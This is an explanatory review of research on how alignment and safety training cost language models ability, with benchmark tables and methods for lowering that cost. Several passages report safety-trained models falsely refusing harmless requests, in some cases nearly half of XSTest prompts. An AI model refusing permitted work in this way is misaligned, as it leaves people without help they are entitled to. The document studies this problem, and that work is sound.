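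| Model | Base | Tuned, chat | Tuned, same prompt as base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 37 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 64 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 | 63 | 66 |

Of the two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the newer one lost 29 points in chat and the older one lost 8, so the way Google tuned each generation evidently mattered more than size. Khalil and Mourad conclude that Gemma 3 forgot facts, because the share of places for which at least one sample contained the correct answer fell from 95% to 69%. But a dozen samples are too few to establish this, since the model may still contain the facts and have become very unlikely to produce them.

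Post-training also improves knowledge less than other skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with nearly the best post-trained models built with similar amounts of computing. The base models were close on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far behind on difficult mathematics and following instructions. Because this comparison uses the most successful post-trained models, it can easily miss losses in ordinary ones.

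Munjal, Christophe and colleagues tested models from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026). Without worked examples, the tuned version of Llama 3 70B scored 32.7 points below its base version on GSM8K. With eight examples, the gap was about four points. These losses are hard to interpret because the base models used a decoding method that explores several first words, while the tuned models used ordinary random sampling. The measured gap also depended on the grader. On another mathematics test, the base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another.

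According to *Information Capacity* (2025), post-training makes models worse at predicting the next token of plain text, and the loss is greater in the latest models. Base models are trained for this task, but the loss matters little to most users because they seldom ask a chatbot to do it.

### More attempts

The trend with size reverses when a model can try a task many times. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

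pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts at every task will solve about 65% of tasks within ten tries. Another might always solve 56% of tasks and never solve the rest, and extra tries would do nothing for it.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on tasks that involve using software tools over several steps. The researchers gave the base models a simple system prompt and interpreted their tool commands leniently. Post-trained models did better on the first attempt, but base models often overtook them with more attempts. In a simulated online shop, the smallest Gemma 4 base model had not caught up with its post-trained version after 128 attempts, while the largest, with 31 billion parameters, caught up after about three.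 By 128 attempts, the largest base model had solved over 85% of the tasks, compared with 56% for its post-trained version.

Post-training made the large model more consistent. The share of shopping tasks it solved on every attempt rose from zero to 26%, while the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44%. That may be worthwhile for someone who needs one reliable answer, but the base model is better for someone who can make many attempts and tell which one worked.

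Oh and colleagues summarize the loss as a "sharpening tax", based on

S(K) = average over k from 1 to K − 1 of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

The tax is the base model's S minus the post-trained model's. With K at 128, it was positive in 36 of 42 cases. But S measures how much a model gains from repeated attempts, not how many tasks it solves. A post-trained model that solved 90% of tasks on the first attempt and never improved would have an S of zero. Compared with a base model that climbed from 10% to 80%, it would show a tax even though it solved more tasks. The points at which base models overtake post-trained ones are better evidence of a loss.

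The order of training may matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT raised the share of GSM8K problems solved in a single try but lowered the share solved within 32 tries. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model expanded what the model could solve. That fits the coding result of Bai and colleagues, who also skipped SFT on sample answers, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

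### Gaps in the evidence on size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) still relies mainly on the two early Anthropic papers for the claim that the tax shrinks with size. Canale's own experiments measure effort, which is closer to Leike's development tax. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the computing needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew as the 0.48th power of size, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. The computing needed to correct false answers hardly changed. In both cases the growth was steeper among the larger models, so extending the trend to bigger ones is risky.

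The comparisons since 2025 that pair base and tuned models use open-weight models, because outsiders need both versions to run the tests. They are only indirect evidence about closed models such as Claude and GPT-6. Comparing finished models with one another doesn't provide direct evidence either. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the tests behind their release, compares their cybersecurity scores with those of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5. All four had been through post-training, so the differences show progress between releases rather than how much ability any of them lost through alignment.

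## Does safety training weaken models trained to reason?

Safety training can weaken reasoning models, sometimes severely, but the loss depends heavily on how developers do the training. The largest losses come from small experiments in which researchers taught a finished reasoning model to refuse harmful requests without thinking about them. Models have usually lost much less ability when their safety training included reasoning or was mixed with training in mathematics and coding.

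A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of words long, before it answers. It may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers teach this by rewarding correct final answers during reinforcement learning, or by SFT on examples of long reasoning. The best-known open-weight example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

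### Training in two stages

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simplified the process of building a reasoning model to two stages, reasoning training followed by safety training on harmful requests paired with refusals. They called the accuracy lost in the second stage the "safety tax".

Developers need to repeat safety training after training a model to reason, because the reasoning training can undo the earlier safety training. Huang and colleagues mainly studied s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training a Qwen model on examples of reasoning. The Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful test questions, and s1.1-32B gave them to 60.4%.

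They then trained all of s1.1-32B's parameters on two safety datasets in separate runs, each using 1,000 examples for five epochs (passes through the data). In DirectRefusal, which they built, every harmful request is followed by the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. In SafeChain, which another team built, the model reasons at length about the request before it refuses.

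The reasoning tests were AIME24 (30 problems from an American school mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems). All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
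| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.91 percentage points. Reasoning training had added only 22.64 points, so the model ended up worse at these tests than the Qwen model it came from. Training on SafeChain roughly halved harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7.09 points.

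These averages give AIME24 as much weight as the other tests, although each AIME24 question is worth 3.33 points. The ten-point fall with SafeChain on that test amounts to three questions. If all 728 questions in the three tests count equally, the loss is about 5 points with SafeChain and 37 with DirectRefusal. The small size of AIME24 exaggerates the SafeChain loss but can't explain the DirectRefusal loss.

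Huang and colleagues tested two more models, using only GPQA. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, fell from 55.56% to 40.40% with DirectRefusal but only to 54.55% with SafeChain, a difference of two questions. The researchers suspect that SafeChain did little damage because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's text. SafeChain also reduced the model's harmful answers only modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO32B, lost 8.08 percentage points of accuracy with SafeChain, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The loss in accuracy was therefore not even roughly proportional to the gain in safety.

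### The disagreement over SafeChain

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *SafeChain* that training on their safety dataset preserves reasoning. To build it, they had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write five responses to each of 50,000 prompts, and kept only prompts for which a safety classifier accepted all five. The dataset has 40,000 examples, and just over half of the prompts are harmless.

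They trained DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models on it. The smaller model's score rose from 83.4% to 83.6% on MATH500 and from 39.3% to 39.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Its AIME24 score fell by two questions, while the larger model's rose by eight.

Not all the gains in this experiment seem to reflect better ability. The smaller model's HumanEval score rose from 39.0% to 63.4%, but safety examples are unlikely to teach programming. The score rose almost as much, to 62.2%, when Jiang and colleagues trained the model on the same prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning first. The original score was probably too low for reasons unrelated to programming skill. On LiveCodeBench, though, training on the GPT-3.5 answers lowered the score from 39.3% to 14.5%.

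The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 SafeChain examples, all of them harmful requests, and found clear losses only in models outside the DeepSeek family. Both groups found little loss in most of DeepSeek's own distilled models.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, retested SafeChain with eight answers per question to reduce noise. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks hardly changed in DeepSeek's 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models and fell by 3.6 points in the 8-billion one. It rose by 2.6 points in Qwen3-8B and fell by 2.9 in Qwen3-32B. A small loss is therefore common but not certain. In Qwen3-32B, which was already fairly safe, SafeChain also raised harmful answers on StrongReject, a set of forbidden requests, from 5.1% to 46.7%, so using it on such a model could worsen both reasoning and safety.

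### Lost ability, short thinking or refusal?

A wrong answer after safety training could mean that the model can no longer solve the problem, that it has learned to stop thinking too early, or that it is refusing a harmless question. Huang and colleagues report benchmark accuracy but not how long the model thought or how often it refused, so readers can't tell from the scores how much each cause contributed.

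There is good evidence that a model trained to think briefly on some prompts can start to do so on others. Lee and colleagues trained models on refusals with and without reasoning, keeping full reasoning in the answers to harmless prompts both times. Removing the reasoning from refusals cut Qwen3-4B's average reasoning accuracy from 77.2% to 57.8%, but cut Qwen3-0.6B's by only 2 points. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may disrupt a model's reasoning, but note that the experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism.

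Training on the DirectRefusal dataset probably works so well on harmful requests because it teaches the model to skip its thinking, which is also why it can harm performance on tasks such as mathematics. Jiang and colleagues found that making DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model skip its thinking, without any training, raised its share of safe responses on StrongReject from 36.4% to 99.7%.

However, short thinking in the safety data doesn't always do this damage. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that short or template-like safety reasoning could preserve more reasoning performance than earlier methods, at similar levels of safety. The training method also matters. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) largely avoided the alignment tax on the same DirectRefusal data by using LoRA, which freezes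 the original parameters and trains small added matrices. When Lee and colleagues also used LoRA, Qwen3-32B lost only 0.3 points from training on DirectRefusal.

Some of the failures may be refusals. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal, and its MATH500 score fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. They found that its answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones relied heavily on stock phrases, such as the fixed thought from the training data. They think the same habit explains why its answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with the original model's. They don't report how many of the mathematics answers were refusals.

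Forgetting mathematics is the least convincing explanation for such a large fall after 1,000 short examples, though accuracy alone can't rule it out. A better test would make the safety-trained model think for longer and check whether its score recovers. Jiang and colleagues extend a model's thinking by replacing the marker that ends it with a word such as "Wait", up to ten times. They used this method to study safety, but using it on MATH500, with refusals counted separately, would help show whether the model has lost ability or only learned to stop thinking too early.

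### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, a problem that users would notice immediately but mathematics benchmarks can miss. XSTest measures it with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, DirectRefusal lowered reasoning accuracy by less than one point in the Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, except for one that improved. But these models then refused between 32% and 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from less than 2%.

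Stock refusal sentences seem to be partly responsible for false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split the responses in safety datasets into the refusal itself and the explanation for it. Training on the explanation alone reduced false refusals, apparently because the stock sentences encourage a model to react to superficial features of a prompt. It rarely made models less safe.

Including harmless examples in the training data also reduces false refusals, though it may let through a few more harmful answers. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on R1-ACT, a safety dataset that includes harmless prompts, and it still answered 81.2% of XSTest. After training on only ten harmful requests from the same dataset, it answered 43.8%. *STAR-1* (2025), which introduced another safety dataset, tested adding up to 915 harmless variants of harmful requests. The models refused less and their average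 reasoning score rose from 56.3% to 57.2%, but their safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Rewriting the safety data

Xie and colleagues, including *Safety Tax*'s lead author, suspect that the tax arises because safety examples are unlike the text the model would write itself. In their method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), the model rewrites each example before training on it. One prompt has it put the reasoning in its own words, and another has it phrase the final response naturally. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or discusses the rewriting task, the original text is used instead.

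The table compares ordinary SFT with DGR. Reasoning is average accuracy on four benchmarks, which differ slightly between the two model sizes, and safety is the average share of safe responses on three tests.

| Model and dataset | Reasoning before | Reasoning, ordinary SFT | Reasoning, DGR | Safety, ordinary SFT | Safety, DGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
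| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

DGR recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points that s1.1-7B had lost with DirectRefusal, but only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost with STAR-1, whose original examples already contained careful reasoning about safety rules. This difference makes it hard to attribute the recovery to the model's own style alone. Rewriting DirectRefusal's single fixed sentence may also produce longer and more varied reasoning, which could explain much of the recovery.

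To test their explanation, Xie and colleagues varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten, and answers became more similar to the original model's. But they measured similarity on the answers to those same problems. A model that stops solving problems will also write different answers, so the correlation doesn't show that drift in style caused the errors. The scores also aren't very stable. With 600 unrewritten examples, accuracy was 29.0% in this experiment but 16.4% in a companion experiment.

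Lee and colleagues provide better support for the idea. In *ThinkSafe*, a model is instructed to refuse and writes its own safety examples, and a safety classifier removes the bad ones. When they swapped examples between two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on the DeepSeek model's examples, compared with about half a point after training on its own. Both sets contained reasoning, so short thinking is a less likely cause here.

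Xie and colleagues also found that training s1.1-7B on ten DirectRefusal examples raised its safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%. The model could evidently already refuse, but it had more trouble telling harmless requests from harmful ones. After the training, it refused nearly half of XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Rewarding safety and reasoning together

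Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning instead of relying on fixed examples. They first fine-tuned each model on safety reasoning for 100 prompts. They then discarded training prompts the model found easy, favoured those of medium difficulty, and trained on safety and reasoning prompts together. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = R_reasoning + α₁ R_harmless + α₂ R_consistent + α₃ R_useful

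The first term rewards an explicit assessment of the request's safety. The others reward a response free of harmful content, a final answer that agrees with the reasoning, and safe advice beyond a bare refusal. The weights α are all 1 by default. The model also earns rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems and for programs that pass tests. SAVeR² uses gradient projection to adjust safety updates that conflict with reasoning.

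Sun, Liu and colleagues call the rewards "verifiable", but the term fits the safety rewards only loosely. A mathematics answer is much easier to check than a safety score, which OpenAI's GPT-4o assigns using guidelines that another language model wrote for each prompt.

The researchers trained three of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models and averaged their scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Their baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, with a single reward for safety.

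| Model size | Original | STAR-1 | GRPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 43.45 | 44.21 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 61.46 | 61.75 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 68.70 | 72.49 | 73.84 |

SAVeR² kept the average score within 1.5 points of the original at every model size, and raised the rate of safe responses to WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, from 53–56% to at least 98%. But it did not eliminate the tax, since the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.76% to 33.73% on LiveCodeBench. Without reasoning prompts mixed into the training data, that score fell further, to 30.13%, and MATH500 dropped from 93.06% to 90.60%. Even this version lost far less than s1.1-7B did with DirectRefusal.

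The remaining problem is false refusal. Across three tests, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests, while a version trained without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones refused 47.7%. A version trained with such prompts refused 22.3%, but its average safety score was about three points lower than that of the version trained without them. The main safety scores reported for the 7-billion-parameter model match those of the version trained without these prompts, so the near-zero tax in the table was probably measured on a model that refused almost half of the harmless requests.

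Sun, Liu and colleagues also applied SAVeR² to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell from 86.63% to 85.29%, while the share of responses whose reasoning handled the risk properly rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. This suggests that the method works at a large scale, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so the small drop is little indication of how the model would do on difficult mathematics.

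### How far this applies to AI developers

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to safety training by reinforcement learning. According to DeepSeek's technical report, R1's reasoning training was followed by a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities", rather than by training on a batch of refusals. A model that is still being trained on mathematics during safety training has much less opportunity to stop thinking or to refuse everything.

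The open-weight OLMo 3 models went through a more realistic training process, and their makers published versions from several stages of it. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter versions gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The rate was 39.0% for the base model, 7.6% for the finished reasoning model and 3.9% for the finished ordinary assistant. This comparison covers only safety, so it doesn't show how much the safety data reduced reasoning accuracy.

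The small supervised experiments are most relevant to people who add refusals to a finished open-weight model. Their model could realistically lose 30 points if they use short stock refusals and adjust every parameter. That figure is a poor estimate of what a large developer loses by including safety data throughout training. SAVeR² is closer to that process and suggests a much smaller loss, but it also starts from finished reasoning models. A developer that mixes in safety data from the start has no earlier model to compare against. To measure the alignment tax, it would have to train a second model in the same way without the safety data, which is expensive at the scale of the leading systems.

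## Why does alignment training cost ability, and which methods lower the cost?

Alignment training can reduce a language model's ability because the model uses the same weights, or parameters, for every task. An update that makes it refuse to write malware also slightly changes how it translates French. Researchers have recovered much of the lost ability by averaging a model with its earlier version, by removing the damaging part of each update, and by training only some parts of the network. None of the three methods recovers all of it, and in some tests they also reduced safety.

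### How an update for one task damages another

Researchers call it forgetting when new training damages an old skill. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* gives an example. Its training data taught a model to prefer detailed answers about company filings and to choose the right software tool, but included no examples of routing, the task of sorting a question into one of five categories by writing a fixed label. Partway through training, about a fifth of the model's routing answers broke the format, typically with invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". That share later fell to 11%, while the share of answers with a valid but wrong label rose to 26%. Even a small update can do a lot of damage, since this training adjusted a set of parameters only 0.034% as large as the model.

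A little calculus shows when this happens. Training lowers a loss, which is a number measuring how badly the model does on some data. The gradient of the loss lists how fast it would rise if each weight increased, so training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If g_s is the gradient of the safety loss and η is the step size, a safety step changes the weights θ by

Δθ = −η g_s

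For a small step, the capability loss changes by roughly its own gradient, g_c, times that change in the weights:

change in capability loss ≈ g_c · Δθ = −η (g_s · g_c)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. If it is positive, the safety step also improves capability, which is an alignment bonus, and if it is negative, capability gets worse.

If a model has only two weights, the safety gradient g_s might be (1, 2) and the capability gradient g_c might be (2, −1.5). Lowering the first weight would reduce both losses, but lowering the second would reduce the safety loss and raise the capability loss. The dot product of the gradients is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1.5) = −1. A safety training step with a step size of 0.1 therefore lowers the safety loss by about 0.5 and raises the capability loss by about 0.1.

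We can remove the conflicting part by subtracting the portion of g_s that lies along g_c:

g_s − [ (g_s · g_c) / (g_c · g_c) ] g_c = (1, 2) + 0.16 × (2, −1.5) = (1.32, 1.76)

The dot product of (1.32, 1.76) and g_c is zero, so the new step leaves capability unchanged to first order. It makes 1 × 1.32 + 2 × 1.76 = 4.84 units of safety progress, compared with 5 before. This 3.2% reduction equals the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the new step would be zero. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, defines a tax rate of the same form, but for directions in a model's internal representations instead of gradients.

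"To first order" means treating the loss as a straight slope, although real losses curve. If the capability loss in this example has a curvature of 1 in every direction, the corrected step raises it by about 0.024, compared with 0.125 for the original step. But training takes many steps, and small errors can add up.

Drift in a model's answers also predicts forgetting, though more roughly. *RL's Razor* (2025) measured drift as the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, and found that it reliably predicted how much the model forgot on old tasks. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in those experiments. Reinforcement learning on a model's own fresh answers caused less drift and less forgetting than SFT. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning did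 just as well, so the training text seems to matter more than the algorithm. This fits the success of safety examples that a model writes or rewrites itself.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting when models trained on their own answers, but the correlation between drift and forgetting was only 0.52, so drift accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Low drift therefore suggests that a model has forgotten less, but developers still need to test its old skills.

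### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind TruthfulQA, tested a simple remedy in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open-weight model, to follow instructions, then trained it on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. In most experiments they used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and is then trained on the one the reward model scores highest. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

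Their remedy averages each weight's values from before and after RLHF:

θ_average = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Here "before" means the instruction-tuned model, not the base model. Lin and colleagues recommend setting α to 0.2, which keeps a fifth of the change that RLHF made. A weight that RLHF moved from 0.50 to 0.80 would become 0.56.

A simple model shows why weights partway between the old and new ones can keep most of the old skills and still gain much of the alignment. Suppose the damage to old skills grows with the square of the distance from the old weights, and the shortfall in alignment grows with the square of the distance from the new ones. Going a fifth of the way then causes 4% of the damage (0.2²) and achieves 36% of the alignment gain (1 − 0.8²). Real models may not follow these formulas. The method also assumes that the weights in between still make a working model, which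 is more likely when one version was trained from the other.

Lin and colleagues give a different explanation. The two models may rely on partly different features of the text. If so, the averaged model can use both sets, which makes it less likely to fail when a few features are misleading. They prove a version of this for a single-layer classifier, which is much simpler than a language model.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, averaging gave better combinations of reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping RLHF early, penalizing changes to the weights and using LoRA. It also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the mix had four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. The researchers think mixing did poorly because the added text covered only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

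The effect of averaging varies by layer. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, the reward and the benchmark scores improved. Early layers probably handle basic features of words that every task needs. The researchers therefore split the network into three parts and searched for the averaging ratio for each part that gave the highest reward, while keeping the mean ratio fixed. Using six or nine parts worked slightly less well, probably because the search began to overfit the reward model.

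The gains on larger models were small. For Zephyr-7B-β, which other developers had trained with DPO, layer-specific averaging raised reading comprehension from 37.47 to 38.93, translation from 36.55 to 37.23 and common sense from 66.34 to 66.55. The model's win rate against GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 8.10% to 9.32%. These gains are relative to the finished DPO model, so they don't show how much of the original tax averaging recovered. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully eliminate the tax.

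Weight averaging takes almost no extra computation if the developer has kept the earlier weights, although the layer-specific version also needs a search with a reward model. Its main weakness is that it undoes wanted changes along with unwanted ones. Sun and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training the model to be safer. Averaging raised the IFEval score for following instructions from 51.94 to 60.44 but lowered the StrongReject safety score from 95.53 to 73.44. A developer who needs reliable refusals would probably not accept that trade-off.

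### Removing the conflicting part of each update

The main method that Sun and colleagues propose is orthogonal gradient projection, which applies the correction in the two-weight example throughout training. They use small samples from two public datasets, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and compute a capability gradient from each. They then turn these gradients into two perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂, and subtract both from every safety gradient:

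g_s − (g_s · u₁) u₁ − (g_s · u₂) u₂

The gradients change as the model learns, so the researchers recompute the two directions every five steps during DPO and every 30 steps during SFT.

This formula removes any overlap between the gradients, including overlap that would have helped. If the capability gradient in the earlier example were (−2, 1.5), the original safety step would improve both safety and capability. The formula would still change the step to (1.32, 1.76), which removes the improvement in capability. An older method, PCGrad, corrects only gradients that conflict.

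Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. In the table, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Benchmark | Qwen, before | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, projection | Llama, before | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, projection |
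|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 | 46.30 | 34.51 | 43.73 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | 56.59 | 99.87 | 94.48 |
| WildChat | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 | 15.80 | 59.40 | 45.80 |

Projection cut Qwen's loss on IFEval from 12.39 points to 0.37 with little change in safety, but it increased the loss on MMLU from 1.36 points to 2.86. For Llama, it recovered 60% of the IFEval loss, but the WildChat safety score ended 13.6 points lower than with ordinary training.

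The paper's headline figures are less informative. Sun and colleagues report that projection increased the "average performance gain" from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. These figures average the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can have a large effect on the average. SimpleQA alone accounts for about 86% of the improvement on Qwen, where the model went from answering 0.5% of the questions correctly to 3%. On Llama it accounts for more than the whole improvement, because the combined results on the other nine benchmarks got slightly worse.

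The method assumes that a few gradients can represent general ability, but in practice it mainly protects the skills those gradients represent. In a test with DPO on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.57 with no projection, 1.94 when the researchers protected only helpfulness, 3.17 when they protected only truthfulness, and 3.35 when they protected both. Recomputing the directions from fresh gradients also matters, since the score fell to 1.50 when the researchers never did so.

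Projection increased SFT time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. SFT with 10,000 general examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes, and its StrongReject scores were 17 points lower than projection's on Qwen and 23 points lower on Llama.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning. Let W be one layer's weight matrix, and let the columns of K be the inputs that layer receives on general tasks. If the safety update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's outputs for those inputs don't change. This avoids the error from approximating the loss as linear, but it still protects only the kinds of input that K represents.

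Safety projection gives up more safety progress when safety and ability overlap more. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the main directions of helpful and harmful updates overlap strongly, with no separate set of directions for safety. It concludes that filtering out safety-related directions also suppresses general learning. The finding doesn't contradict the results of Sun and colleagues, who filter out capability directions instead, and only two of them in a space of billions of weights. But it suggests that protecting many more skills at once could reduce safety progress.

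### Training only some attention heads

A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that each control which earlier words the model draws on as it processes text. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, suspected that a minority of heads cause most of the lost ability. Their method, conflict-aware sparse tuning (CAST), scores every head before safety training and trains only those with low scores.

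The score for head h is

C(h) = ½ [ 1 − cos(g_s, g_c) ] × exp( H_ability − H_safety )

The first factor measures how strongly the safety and capability gradients for that head conflict, from 0 when they point the same way to 1 when they are opposite. The gradients in the two-weight example would give 0.59. The second factor measures how much the head matters. Cai and colleagues switch off one head at a time, record how much ability and refusals change, and rank each effect among all the heads on a scale from 0 to 1. A head that ranks at 0.9 for ability and 0.2 for safety would get a second factor of about 2 and, with a first factor of 0.59, a score of about 1.2.

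They calculated the scores from 500 MMLU questions and 500 harmful prompts. They then trained three models on 10,000 examples, half of them harmless, and compared the results of training different sets of heads. The training changed only the part of each head that forms its queries. Ability in the table is the average of two multiple-choice tests and two math tests, and safety is the average of three sets of harmful prompts.

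| Heads trained | Llama ability | Llama safety | Qwen ability | Qwen safety | Mistral ability | Mistral safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.10 | 67.22 | 76.89 | 57.33 | 35.47 | 50.11 |
| All | 36.78 | 90.61 | 49.91 | 88.67 | 26.07 | 73.03 |
| Random quarter | 57.81 | 94.43 | 70.47 | 78.56 | 30.86 | 66.07 |
| Quarter with most conflict | 56.02 | 91.79 | 54.83 | 77.32 | 19.27 | 70.22 |
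| Quarter with least conflict | 61.34 | 92.62 | 73.29 | 81.50 | 32.54 | 65.14 |

Training only the quarter of heads with the least conflict preserved far more ability than training every head. But training a random quarter gave 74% to 88% of that improvement, so most of the benefit came from training fewer heads. Choosing them by conflict score added 1.7 to 3.5 points of ability. Qwen and Mistral kept more ability partly because they learned less safety, since both ended 7 to 8 points lower on safety than the versions with every head trained.

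Most of the ability that Llama and Qwen lost was in mathematics. When Cai and colleagues trained all the heads, Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 91.0% to 24.2%, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. Some of the wrong answers seem to reflect changes in how the model responds. Given a problem about the total number of frogs in two lakes, one with 45 frogs and the other with 20% fewer, the trained model skipped the working and answered 66 instead of 81. It refused to answer another problem about how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes. As with reasoning models trained to refuse, a lower score doesn't prove that the model has forgotten any mathematics.

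CAST works only if the scores identify the right heads for every skill. When Cai and colleagues calculated the scores from GSM8K instead of MMLU, the quarter of heads with the least conflict was no longer the best choice. On Llama it gave an average ability of 54.71, compared with 62.05 for the next quarter up. They think that switching off a single head understates its importance for reasoning, because other heads can often make up for it.

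They also report that the scores predict how much ability the model loses in training, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.95, but each correlation is calculated from only four groups of heads. Scoring one head takes about a minute on a high-end chip, even with only 100 samples, so scoring all 1,024 heads in this Llama model would take roughly 17 hours on one chip, or less if the work were split across several.

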